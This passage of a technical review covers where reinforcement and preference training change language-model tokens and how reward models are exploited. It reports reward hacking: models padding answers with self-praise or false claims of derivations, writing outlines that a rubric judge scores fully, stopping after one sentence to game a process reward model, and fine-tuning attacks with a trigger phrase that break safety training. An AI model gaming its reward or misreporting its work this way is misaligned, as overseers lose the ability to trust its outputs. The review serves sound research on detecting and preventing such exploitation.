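| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
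| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.47%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.89%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

The token counts are averages per response and exclude interventions where both models picked the same token. On AIME 2024, 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model were enough to give the base model the whole benefit of training, and 29 tokens from the base model were enough to remove that benefit from the SimpleRL model. Accuracy changed steadily as the number of swaps grew, so the benefit was spread over many tokens.

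The trained model picks each of the 38 tokens based on the text so far, so they can't be given to the base model as a fixed list, and the software needs both models at every position to know when to intervene. In the reverse experiment, most of the inserted base tokens were reasonable, and many looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced, yet they still made the solution go wrong. On AIME 2025, accuracy with SimpleRL even fell below the base model's 5.3%. Part of the damage may therefore come from switching between models mid-solution.

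Inserting base tokens wherever the models disagree is much like applying an unlimited KL penalty at those positions after training. Here it erased all of the model's gains. A model trained under such a penalty from the start might have found another way to improve, but the result is a reason not to treat high divergence as a sign of over-optimization.

Restoring a model's wording from before training can also reveal where it exploits its reward, but it did not for SimpleRL and DAPO, because training and evaluation both scored whether the final answer was right. There was almost no gap between the two scores, and the swapped tokens raised both, so they show where training helped. Locating exploitation would require making the same swaps on a model trained against an imperfect reward model, then scoring the results with that reward model and with a gold model or human judges.

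Meng and colleagues also tried using divergence during training, multiplying each token's advantage by a weight that depended on how much recent updates had changed the model's predictions at that token. One version gave the most-changed tokens up to 15% more weight, and another gave them up to 15% less. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 45.1% with the first version, 44.9% with the second and 42.5% with ordinary DAPO. Since opposite weightings helped about equally, the experiment gives no reason to favour tokens that are already changing over tokens that are not.

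### Tighter clipping moves the change

SimpleRL and DAPO differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to isolate a constraint's effect on the pattern of token changes. For a cleaner comparison, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, once with an upper clipping limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2.

Under the tighter limit, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger. Average divergence at the beginning of the response was also higher. The overall distribution of divergences differed in the same way on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, though these results come from a single pair of models.

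Arithmetic suggests that the looser limit mainly helps unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by at most 11%, so neither limit restricts it. A token at 1% has to grow fifty-fold to reach 50%, which takes about 22 batches at 20% per batch and about 16 at 28%. In line with this, the model trained with 0.28 more often promoted tokens that had very low probabilities in the base model, and more of its large changes fell where the base model's predictions had been confident.

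With the tighter limit, the large changes were mostly at positions where the base model had been uncertain, and the trained model put most of the probability there on one or two tokens. This may also explain why the change was larger at the beginning of a response. Lyu and colleagues found that two Llama models were least certain over the first few tokens, and if the same holds here, training has the most uncertainty to reduce at those positions.

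The limit was the same for every token, but it affected which tokens changed and by how much. A tighter limit can reduce the number of positions that change and still leave more change in one part of the response. In this case, tightening clipping to protect the opening of a response would have made the opening change more.

### Safety training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For each of 330 harmful requests, it took a harmful answer written by another model and computed the KL divergence between the two versions at each token. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

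Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of the opening words alone. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base Llama's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model could therefore look safe after learning little more than a few opening words, which the researchers call a shortcut or a reward hacking scheme. People rarely write training examples that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning also almost never samples a harmful opening that it could correct. The researchers used the finding to design a fine-tuning objective that limits changes to the first tokens most strongly.

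Qi and colleagues' measurement doesn't quite show that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens, which is how they describe the result. The chain rule divides the total KL among positions only when the text comes from the trained model, and the safety-trained models would almost never have written the harmful answers it used. Low KL late in such an answer means training taught the model little about how to recover from a bad start. The early change was mostly good, since the model should refuse these requests.

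A high early average could reflect the position itself or the words that tend to occur there. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given safety instructions, on 500 responses that the uninstructed model wrote to harmful requests. KL peaked in the first 10 tokens and subsided after about 30. For the ten tokens with the highest KL, they split the value into the amount typical of the position and an excess specific to the token, and found that the excess was larger. These tokens included words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting marks such as the double asterisk used for bold text.

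These figures describe what safety instructions change, which is the training method's target rather than its result. The researchers also chose the ten tokens with the highest KL, which made a large excess likely. The KL at a position depends only on the text before it, so a high value for "Sure" means the two models' predictions differed where the uninstructed model went on to write "Sure". Still, the result suggests that a penalty on the first ten positions would treat very different tokens alike.

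Fu and colleagues then used the instructed copy as a teacher. A model that imitated fixed safe responses still differed from the teacher throughout the response. A model that learned from the teacher's predictions on responses it had written itself matched the teacher more closely in the opening and on the formatting marks. Both models learned from the same prompts, but the training method affected where they still differed from the teacher.

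Safety training can also change a model's token predictions well past the opening words of a response. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that write out their reasoning before answering. A grading model scored whether the reasoning assessed the risk and agreed with the answer, whether the response avoided harmful content, and whether the answer was useful. The researchers averaged per-token KL from the base model at each position and found that it stayed high along the response on safety data and low on general data.

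Young's argument about where the reward gives a training signal predicts this difference, because here the reasoning also affected the score. The uniform penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 for the smaller models and 0.01 for the largest, did not confine the change to the opening. The evidence is less precise than Meng and colleagues' figures, because Sun and colleagues present only average curves, and the average at a late position covers only the responses long enough to reach it. A short round of imitation before the reinforcement learning may also have contributed to the spread.

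### Branching points and planning tokens

Measuring divergence requires models from both before and after training, but token entropy can be measured before training begins. This makes it a convenient guide to where change will matter. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had some of the highest averages, while word endings and pieces of mathematical expressions had some of the lowest. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the solution can go in different directions from there.

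They tested this by changing the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make token choices more random. Lowering the temperature only at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it at the forks did far less harm than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense.

The high-entropy positions, or forks, were mostly the same before and after reinforcement learning. After training, 86.7% of a Qwen3-14B model's top fifth of positions by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Wang, Yu and colleagues then trained models with DAPO using gradients from only the top fifth of tokens by entropy. For a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7%, with gains of 7.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. For an 8-billion-parameter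 model, the average rose only from 53.7% to 54.2%. Training the smaller model on only the other four-fifths of tokens worked much worse.

Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training on the forking tokens helps because it keeps the model exploring. Training on them alone kept overall entropy higher than training on all tokens. None of these runs had a KL penalty, and the reward was again a check of the final answer, so the gain isn't evidence that the model exploited the reward less.

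Training can also make large changes at tokens where entropy is low. Wang, Yu and colleagues report that training mainly altered entropy where it was already high, whereas Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also made large changes where the base model had been confident. These findings are compatible because the probabilities at a token can change greatly while its entropy stays the same. Suppose the base model writes a plus sign with a probability of 99% and a minus sign with 1%, and training reverses the two. The entropy is 0.06 nats before and after, but the per-token KL is about 4.5 nats. A constraint that is loose at high-entropy tokens and tight elsewhere would hold back this kind of correction.

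Most high-entropy tokens have nothing to do with planning, according to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). To identify planning language by its use, they extracted phrases of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They were looking for phrases like "Let's try a different approach." They counted every token in the phrases they kept as a planning token and all others as execution tokens.

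More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest marked differences in wording or calculation that left the overall approach unchanged. The two figures imply that planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text, so they could not have accounted for most of the high-entropy tokens. The list of phrases is also deliberately incomplete, which lowers the count further. Even so, someone who uses high entropy to find strategic decisions will mostly find other kinds of tokens.

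The tokens that improve also change during training. In several models, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that confidence in execution tokens rose quickly at first, and then the variety of planning phrases grew along with accuracy. The early phase was short or absent in stronger models.

They concluded that planning tokens should get more credit, so they raised each one's advantage by 20% of its absolute value. An advantage of +1 becomes +1.2, and −1 becomes −0.8. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy from 68.5% with GRPO to 73.1%, but it slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on two of six benchmarks. Encouraging entropy at every token did worse than plain GRPO on five of the six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

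The extra credit can spread planning phrases that make no difference to the outcome, which matters when the reward is flawed. For example, a phrase that appears in four responses with an advantage of +1 and four with −1 gets a total push of +1.6 instead of zero. When the reward is an answer check, the phrase itself adds no reward, and the only harm may be some padding. But "I have double-checked this" could also appear in many solutions and only once in each. If it were on the list of planning phrases and the reward model also overrated it, the extra credit would speed up the exploitation.

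## Measurements of reward models: which parts of a response earn the reward

Comparing a model before and after training shows where its behaviour changed, but not where the reward is wrong. Editing a response can show which parts affect its score, but a change in score is an error only if the edit didn't also change the response's true quality.

### What the first half of a response reveals

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut every response in three public sets of preference pairs to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25%. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested them on RewardBench. This standard benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, and guessing scores about 50%.

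| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Reward models trained on half of each response matched, or nearly matched, the overall accuracy of those trained on full responses. Accuracy changed more within some categories. Halving the responses in the RLHFlow data raised accuracy on reasoning problems from 59.8% to 83.7% and slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary chat and safety. With the Skywork data, reasoning accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points and chat accuracy fell by about as much. The later text therefore held useful information about chat responses but seems to have made the reward models less accurate on reasoning.

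DPO gave a similar result. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.5% of comparisons against a baseline model, with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length. Training on full responses raised this to 24.9%, and training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%. Training on the first third gave 23.5%, and training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, slightly below the rate before training.

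Qi, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is concentrated in the early tokens, though "early" here can mean the first half of a response, which may be hundreds of tokens in a long answer. When they trained reward models on only the first tenth of UltraFeedback responses, accuracy averaged over four criteria was 70.5%, against 88% with full responses, so later tokens also carry some of the signal.

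There are also two ordinary reasons why a shortened response might predict the preference. First, a writer who starts well usually continues well, so the quality of the opening can predict the quality of the text that the reward model never sees. Second, cutting every response by the same proportion leaves the longer one longer. If the annotators preferred long answers, a reward model could still learn that from the shortened pairs, even though length is a property of the whole response.

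The same researchers found that KL between a DPO model and its reference was highest over the early tokens. Sampling the first tokens from the DPO model and the rest from the reference model earned more reward at a given KL than blending the two models throughout. Another reward model scored the responses in that test, so the higher reward could reflect better answers or exploitation of the scoring model. The researchers warn that training on truncated data may improve the metrics while taking a model further from what people value.

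Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, instead found that a Skywork reward model that outputs a single number was most accurate when planted errors came near the end of a response. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false or harmful statements at different positions. In a second copy, they put similar but true or harmless statements in the same places. Across 7,200 such pairs, they measured how often a reward model preferred the clean copy. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, did better with errors at the beginning or end than in the middle, and generally got worse as responses got longer.

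Huang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model attends to late text because the two inputs in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only afterwards. They tested only two models, but their result is compatible with the truncation results. Early text can be enough to predict which response people preferred, while a trained reward model reacts more strongly to a late error. The truncation results therefore don't show that reward models go wrong mainly in the opening.

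### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

When a response is one token long, its whole score belongs to that token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this to test ten open reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

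Rankings differed considerably between models. Two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words, "LOVE" and "freedom". One gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mostly to fragments of computer code, but both also placed some names for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think these names scored low because they appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety data. If so, the reward models learned to penalize words because of the responses they appeared in.

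Common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive a word is, more common words still scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They suspect this bias comes from the pretrained models on which developers build reward models. A KL penalty would do little about it because the reference model also gives common words high probabilities, so a trained model can use an overrated common word more often without adding much KL.

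To compare the scores with human judgements, the researchers used a website where people vote on which of two things they rank higher. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between people and reward models and 0.55 between pairs of reward models, where 1 is perfect agreement. People had ranked "Universe" first out of more than 7,000 items, but its average rank among the reward models was 320. The voters saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some of the gap isn't error. One-word answers are also unusual inputs for a reward model, and a word's score may change completely inside a paragraph.

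### Dividing a score among tokens

For longer responses, researchers estimate each token's share of the score. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in reward when a meaningless token takes its place:

I_i = R(response) − R(response with token i replaced)

They use the padding token as the replacement, because it almost never appears inside a response. Computing this exactly takes one run of the reward model per token, so they approximate it:

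I_i ≈ g_i · (e_i − e_pad)

Here e_i and e_pad are embeddings, the vectors that represent the two tokens inside the reward model, and g_i is the gradient of the reward with respect to e_i. One forward and one backward pass give the influence of every token.

Wu and colleagues use these influences to adjust a reasoning step's score for each token. Each token gets the step's score R_s times (1 + 0.5w_i), where w_i is the absolute value of the token's influence divided by the sum of absolute values for the step. If a step scores 0.8 and its four tokens have influences of 0.4, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the first two tokens get 0.96 each and the other two get 0.84 each. The second token gets the same bonus as the first even though it lowered the score. A version that used the sign did worse in their experiments.

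The method uses the step's own score as a floor because the influences can be noisy. Adding these token rewards to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 48.0% to 53.8%. The baseline checked only the final answer, so part of the gain may come from having step scores at all.

Other methods ask different questions about a token:

- *Grad2Reward* (2026) also uses gradients, but takes them from the probability that a language model acting as judge gives to its verdict.
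- *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to mark the tokens that satisfy or violate each requirement in the prompt.
- *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) replays a response with and without the information that the checker uses, such as a reference answer, and scores each token by how far the two sets of predictions differ. In one example, a database query reads from a table called "telephone" that doesn't exist, where the reference answer uses "phone".

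### Why an influential token need not be the flaw

All of these methods try to show which tokens affect the score or one of its criteria. Some tokens should have a large effect. For the recipe question, a perfect reward model would be extremely sensitive to "750", and attribution would correctly assign most of the score to it. Calling a token a flaw also requires knowing how it affects true quality, which the influence formula does not include.

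The opposite mistake, where the score fails to change when it should, is easier to overlook because attribution can't find it. If the reward model gives 725 g and 750 g the same score, the number may get an influence near zero even though the reward is wrong there. Attribution also can't trace an error to missing text, such as a derivation that the response promises but never gives.

The effect of one token can also depend on others. Suppose a response contains both "I have double-checked this" and "This answer is verified", and the score rises by 0.8 whether one or both are present. Deleting either sentence leaves the score unchanged, so each appears to have no influence, although deleting both would lower the score by 0.8. Replacing a single word can also garble the text, which may itself lower the score. The gradient shortcut adds another error because it describes only the effect of very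 small changes to an embedding, and replacing a word is a large change.

A reward model can also penalize tokens that come after a mistake. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a reward model to score every token of worked solutions that contained a planted mistake. The largest one-token drop in reward was close to the mistake more often than chance would predict. In one grade-school math example, the reward fell sharply at the first wrong step, and the tokens after it also received penalties. Penalizing every low-scoring token in that example would therefore also penalize tokens that merely follow the mistake.

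A stronger test changes the suspected part of the response while keeping the meaning, then measures both the proxy reward and true quality. It works best on text from a model already trained against the reward, since training exposes flaws that nobody thought to look for.

### High scores for steps, few correct answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran such a test on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems. They used the process reward model's score as the only reward and tracked the share of correct answers separately.

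With a Skywork process reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3–4%. With a Qwen process reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so accuracy could rise only a little, but the reward should then have stayed low too.

The researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of the Skywork gain was style. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395).

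The other 57% remained after rephrasing, and Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component. It may not reflect better reasoning, because rewording can leave elaborate but useless steps in place, and accuracy had hardly improved during training. The 43% can't be traced to particular tokens, because the rephrasing changed wording throughout the solution.

Before any training, the same kind of rephrasing had barely changed scores, by an average of −0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and −0.01 for the Qwen model. That test alone would have suggested that style hardly affects the reward. Part of the difference after training may be due to model size, since the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. The more likely reason is that training favors the styles that score best, rather than the ordinary styles that rewording usually produces.

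By the end of the Qwen run, the model replied to every prompt with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This process reward model scores steps for mistakes, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step, so a reply with no mathematics, and therefore no mistakes, can earn a high reward. The sentence is harmless as an opening, but the model exploits the reward by stopping after it. Attribution could only divide the reward among the words of the sentence, and a heavier penalty on those words would not address the problem of stopping too early.

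### Planting a flaw and watching it spread

For open-ended tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judge uses to score each response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier reports of models writing long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. Such cases are hard to study because a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when the exploitation began.

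In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known flaw to the reward. One judge scored the response normally, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if it found a specific feature. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular output format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each feature separately, using an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and a medical one (HealthBench), for a total of eight runs.

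Six of the eight ended in reward hacking. The researchers dated the start of the hacking to the step when the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed a threshold.

| Run | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
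| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses. A ratio below 1 means it was rarer in the good ones. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and was the last to increase sharply. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to accompany good work, training reinforces it even without the bonus, so the model finds the bonus sooner. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus.

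Once exploitation began, the incidence of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run but one. The exception was the format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The researchers think the format was hard for the model to produce. When they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others 95–100%. Their explanation is reasonable but rests on one slow run. Ease of writing might also help explain why exploits are so often stock phrases.

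True quality suffered, though unevenly. On a separate instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained without a planted flaw scored 33.3, and the three hacked models scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On the medical test, only the self-praising model fell below its starting point, from 42.8 to 36.1. The models rewarded for words and blessings still improved slightly while exploiting their rewards, but less than the model trained without a planted flaw.

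*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a reward flaw that nobody planted. Its baseline model first learned to imitate responses by a stronger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score, then trained by reinforcement learning on science questions. After 600 steps, many responses contained false claims that they included a derivation or explanation. The researchers flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses for such claims and had the same judge regrade them with instructions to give no credit for claims alone. This regrading and a further check that the quoted evidence actually appeared in the responses lowered the average score for all 4,096 from 0.83 to 0.40.

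In another run, the model wrote outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and to state a clear final answer, and received 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

A model that was instead prepared by writing its own responses and learning from the stronger model's predictions on them showed few signs of either exploit under the same judge. Since the judge had the same weakness in both cases, whether the model learned to exploit it, and in which part of the response, also depended on what the model already tended to write.

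### Exploits in one place and exploits spread throughout

These exploits take up very different amounts of a response.

| Exploit | Where it sits | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise after the answer | A closing sentence or two | Delete them, and the answer is intact |
| Claim of a missing derivation | One sentence | Delete it, and the derivation is still missing |
| Overrated words | Single words in many places | Many small replacements |
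| Rewarded format | Headings and sections | Reorganize the response |
| Outline in place of an answer | Nearly every line | Write the answer |
| Impressive mathematical style | Wording throughout | Rewrite everything |

Four of the six successful planted exploits appeared as closing phrases or postscripts: both kinds of self-praise, and the words and blessings on HealthBench. The researchers chose what to reward, so this is weak evidence about where natural flaws lie. But it shows that a model can exploit its reward at the end of a response, where a penalty concentrated on the first few tokens would have no direct effect.

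A token-dependent penalty can target an exploit that sits in one span, but not length, tone or confidence, which are spread across the response. A more confident response may say "is" instead of "may be" in a dozen places, and each change is small and reasonable on its own.

Training can make responses much longer while adding little KL. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of ending its response after each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. If training halves that chance, the average doubles to 200. The KL is only about 0.0015 nats per token, or about 0.31 for the whole response. The double-checking sentence in the recipe example added about ten times as much, nearly all of it at one token. A penalty that is heavier wherever per-token KL is high would therefore penalize that sentence but do little to discourage padding.

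## Preference losses that weight the KL penalty token by token

In DPO, the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's serves as both reward and penalty. Several methods change how much each token's log-ratio counts. Two of them, both from 2026, have losses of the same form, even though they are described as treating important tokens in opposite ways.

### Splitting DPO's reward into tokens

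DPO's implicit reward for a response is a sum of one term per token:

r̂_t = β log( π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t) )

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) interpret these terms as rewards for individual tokens. They trained a model with DPO, then used its token terms as the reward in a PPO run. This run matched ordinary PPO's performance using an eighth as much data.

For an optimal policy, r̂_t equals Q − V, the value of the chosen token minus the value of the text before it. So it is large where the model makes a decision, which may not be where the reward is wrong. In the recipe example, with β = 0.1, the implicit reward in the double-checking sentence is about 0.38 at "I" and almost zero at "checked".

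Preference labels also don't determine how reward is divided among a response's tokens, because they depend only on each response's total reward. For example, moving 0.2 of reward from one token to the token before it leaves the total unchanged.

### Letting β vary by position

Now give each position its own coefficient β_t. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, assign each token its own reward r_t and solve each position separately. As before, the best next-token distribution is the reference distribution times exp(r_t/β_t), divided by a normalizer Z_t. Rearranging gives

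r_t = β_t log( π*(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t) ) + β_t log Z_t

They define a token's credit as c_t = β/β_t, so halving the token's penalty doubles its credit. The first term on the right is then r̂_t/c_t.

In ordinary DPO, the normalizer depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The per-token normalizer Z_t depends on all the text so far, so once the two responses differ by a single token, every later normalizer can differ too, and the subtraction leaves a remainder.

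The remainder comes from solving the positions separately. If the value of each token includes everything that follows it, as in the earlier derivation of the optimal policy, then

β_t log( π*(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t) ) = V(h_t + y_t) − V(h_t)

The V terms of adjacent tokens cancel when summed over a response, leaving r(x, y) − V(x). Because V(x) is the same for both responses, DPO has an exact token-weighted version, which multiplies each token's log-ratio by β_t instead of β. Tokens with a heavier penalty therefore get a larger weight in the loss.

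This works only if β_t depends solely on the text before position t. A fixed schedule by position meets that condition, but a weight that depends on the rest of the response, or on the other response in the pair, does not.

Se-DPO and *TGDPO* (2025) handle the remainder differently. Se-DPO treats its loss as an approximation and keeps the average credit in each response at 1, so that raising all the credits together can't enlarge the remainder. *TGDPO*, which guides DPO with token rewards from an already trained model, drops the remainder on the grounds that adding a constant inside the logistic function doesn't change which direction improves the fit. This is true for a single pair if the remainder doesn't depend on the model being trained. But with many pairs, the constant changes how much each pair counts, so dropping it can change the direction of the combined update.

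### Token-level DPO and SparsePO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, kept β uniform but ran into the same normalizers, because they valued each token by what would follow if the reference model finished the response. They removed the normalizers by comparing each token with the reference model's average token at the same position. The normalizer is the same for every token there, so it cancels and leaves

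β log( π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t) ) + β KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The second term is a *forward* KL, which averages over the reference model's tokens instead of the trained model's. The loss compares the sum of both terms across the two responses. Zeng and colleagues noticed that DPO moved the model further from the reference on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their second version, TDPO2, therefore uses the KL term only to restrain change on rejected responses, with an adjustable strength.

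In one test, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from their openings, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. In measurements taken every 100 training steps, both versions earned more reward than DPO at low KL. On a dialogue dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with TDPO2 reached an accuracy of 67.3%, against 59.4% with DPO, and gave more varied responses. But when *TGDPO* repeated the comparison with newer models and benchmarks, Token-level DPO performed "very close" to DPO.

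Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, added weights, called masks, that vary by token. One mask multiplies a token's log-ratio and another multiplies its KL term. The two masks can be identical or separate. In one variant, the masks come from the reference model's internal activations. In another, small networks learn the mask values during training and set many of them to exactly zero.

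The aim was to keep a few important tokens near the reference and let the rest move freely. But if both of a token's masks are zero, the token drops out of the loss. It then has no penalty or training signal of its own, so its probability changes only when training on other tokens changes the model's shared weights.

The printed derivation also mistakenly replaces the forward KL with the ordinary KL and reverses its sign. The resulting loss favours low KL on preferred responses and high KL on rejected ones. This is the opposite of Token-level DPO, which the loss is supposed to match when every mask equals 1.

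Christopoulou and colleagues ran the film-review task with values of β from 0.01 to 20 and tested the models every 100 steps. The classifier both labelled the training pairs and scored the finished reviews. This resembles the design of Gao and colleagues, with the classifier as the gold model and DPO's implicit reward as the proxy. Activation masks scored higher than DPO at moderate KL. Learned masks let the model move much further from the reference with little or no loss in classifier score. TDPO2 did not beat the first version of Token-level DPO here, contrary to the original result.

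That is the best tracking of quality in this group of methods, but the task is unusually simple. A word such as "good" affects the score and is also exactly what the task asks for, so the model has little to exploit. The researchers plotted the classifier's score but not the implicit reward, so the plot can't show where the two diverge.

On the other tasks, they compared finished models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 7.22 on a set of reasoning and instruction tests before preference training. After preference training on helpfulness and harmlessness data, it averaged 6.65 with shared masks and 5.74 with DPO, so the masks reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In code generation, models trained with shared masks solved 64.8% of problems at least once in 100 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 62.4% for DPO. On another benchmark, these models did worse than DPO, solving 42.7%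 compared with 46.3%.

### Holding the first tokens in place

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* sets the weights by position. The aim is to stop later fine-tuning from undoing safety training's changes to the opening tokens. The loss for each token is

−(2/β_t) log σ( β_t log( π(y_t | h_t) / π_aligned(y_t | h_t) ) )

where π_aligned is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. The gradient is that of ordinary imitation, multiplied by 2σ(−β_t × log-ratio). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. Once a token's probability has risen by a factor of 2.7, the multiplier is 0.95 if β_t is 0.1 but only 0.24 if β_t is 2. The loss never pulls a token's probability back down, so it behaves more like a soft form of clipping than like a KL penalty.

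Qi, Panda and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three datasets meant to break its safety training, and separately on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics. The first three columns below give the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4.

| Constraint | 100 harmful examples | "Obedient agent" persona | Hidden trigger phrase | Mathematics accuracy |
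|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 79.5% | 90.9% | 41.7% |
| Uniform, β = 0.1 | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| Uniform, β = 0.5 | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| Uniform, β = 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Stronger on first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4% |

The position-weighted constraint beat the uniform 0.5 setting on all four measures. The strongest uniform setting was even safer, but it left the model far worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning, when it scored 25.5%. Part of the benefit depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without that warm-up, the position-weighted model gave harmful answers 29.1% of the time after the first attack and 69.6% after the second.

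This is the most direct comparison of uniform and varying weights among these methods, and the varying weights performed better. But the model was imitating fixed texts, so it had no proxy reward to exploit. The experiment shows that a position-weighted constraint can preserve behaviour at known positions. It measures safety and task performance only at the end of each run.

### Weights from attention

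*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference model's attention to identify the important tokens. The researchers prompt the model with both responses and have it answer with one letter for the better response. A language model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one, so the researchers take the attention from that letter to every token of the two responses. They average over both orders of presentation, reset the first token to an average weight because models attend to it regardless of its content, and rescale so that the weights in each response average 1. Each weight then multiplies that token's log-ratio in the DPO loss.

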